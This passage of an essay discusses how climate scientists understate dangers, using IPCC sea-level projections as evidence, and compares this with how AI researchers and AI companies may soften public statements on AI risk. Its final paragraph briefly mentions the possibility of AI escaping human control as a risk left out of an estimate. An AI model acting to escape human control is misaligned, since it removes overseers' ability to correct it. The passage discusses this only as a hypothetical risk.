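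Brysse and colleagues think that fear of such attacks is one reason climate scientists tend to understate dangers, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence comes from projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that summarises climate research for governments. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures since 1990 had risen in the upper part of the projected range.

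The researchers also interviewed scientists who had worked on these reports. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones in the report. This resembles Coxon's claim that people at AI companies soften their public statements. Both were describing what colleagues privately believed, which outsiders can't check.

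Brysse and colleagues think that scientists lean towards milder conclusions partly because they fear critics and partly because they value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. This tendency may be stronger in groups that have to agree on a text, which would be a reason to expect joint statements about AI to be milder than what many signers believe.

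The evidence suggests a general bias but is not conclusive. Brysse and colleagues relied on a few earlier comparisons, several of which used overlapping data. Sea level projections were too low partly because scientists underestimated ice loss, and one mistake about ice could produce several low forecasts without any general reluctance to alarm people. The IPCC's first report erred the other way, predicting more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed.

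This evidence doesn't show that AI researchers understate the danger too. IPCC scientists weren't selling the cause of the problem, whereas the head of an AI company may profit from sounding either alarming or reassuring. Climate scientists could also compare their forecasts with measurements after a few years, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a careful scientist can mislead people by leaving something out. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of it were unreliable. The report explained this in caveats, and several of the scientists who wrote it later defended the decision as the best judgement possible at the time. But soon after the report came out, some scientists published estimates as high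 as two metres.

The authors had considered presenting their range as a probable lower bound. A safety researcher who has studied only how terrorists might misuse AI could do something similar. She could give the legislator her estimate for that danger and tell him that it leaves out the possibility of AI escaping human control, which worries her more but she doesn't know how to calculate.
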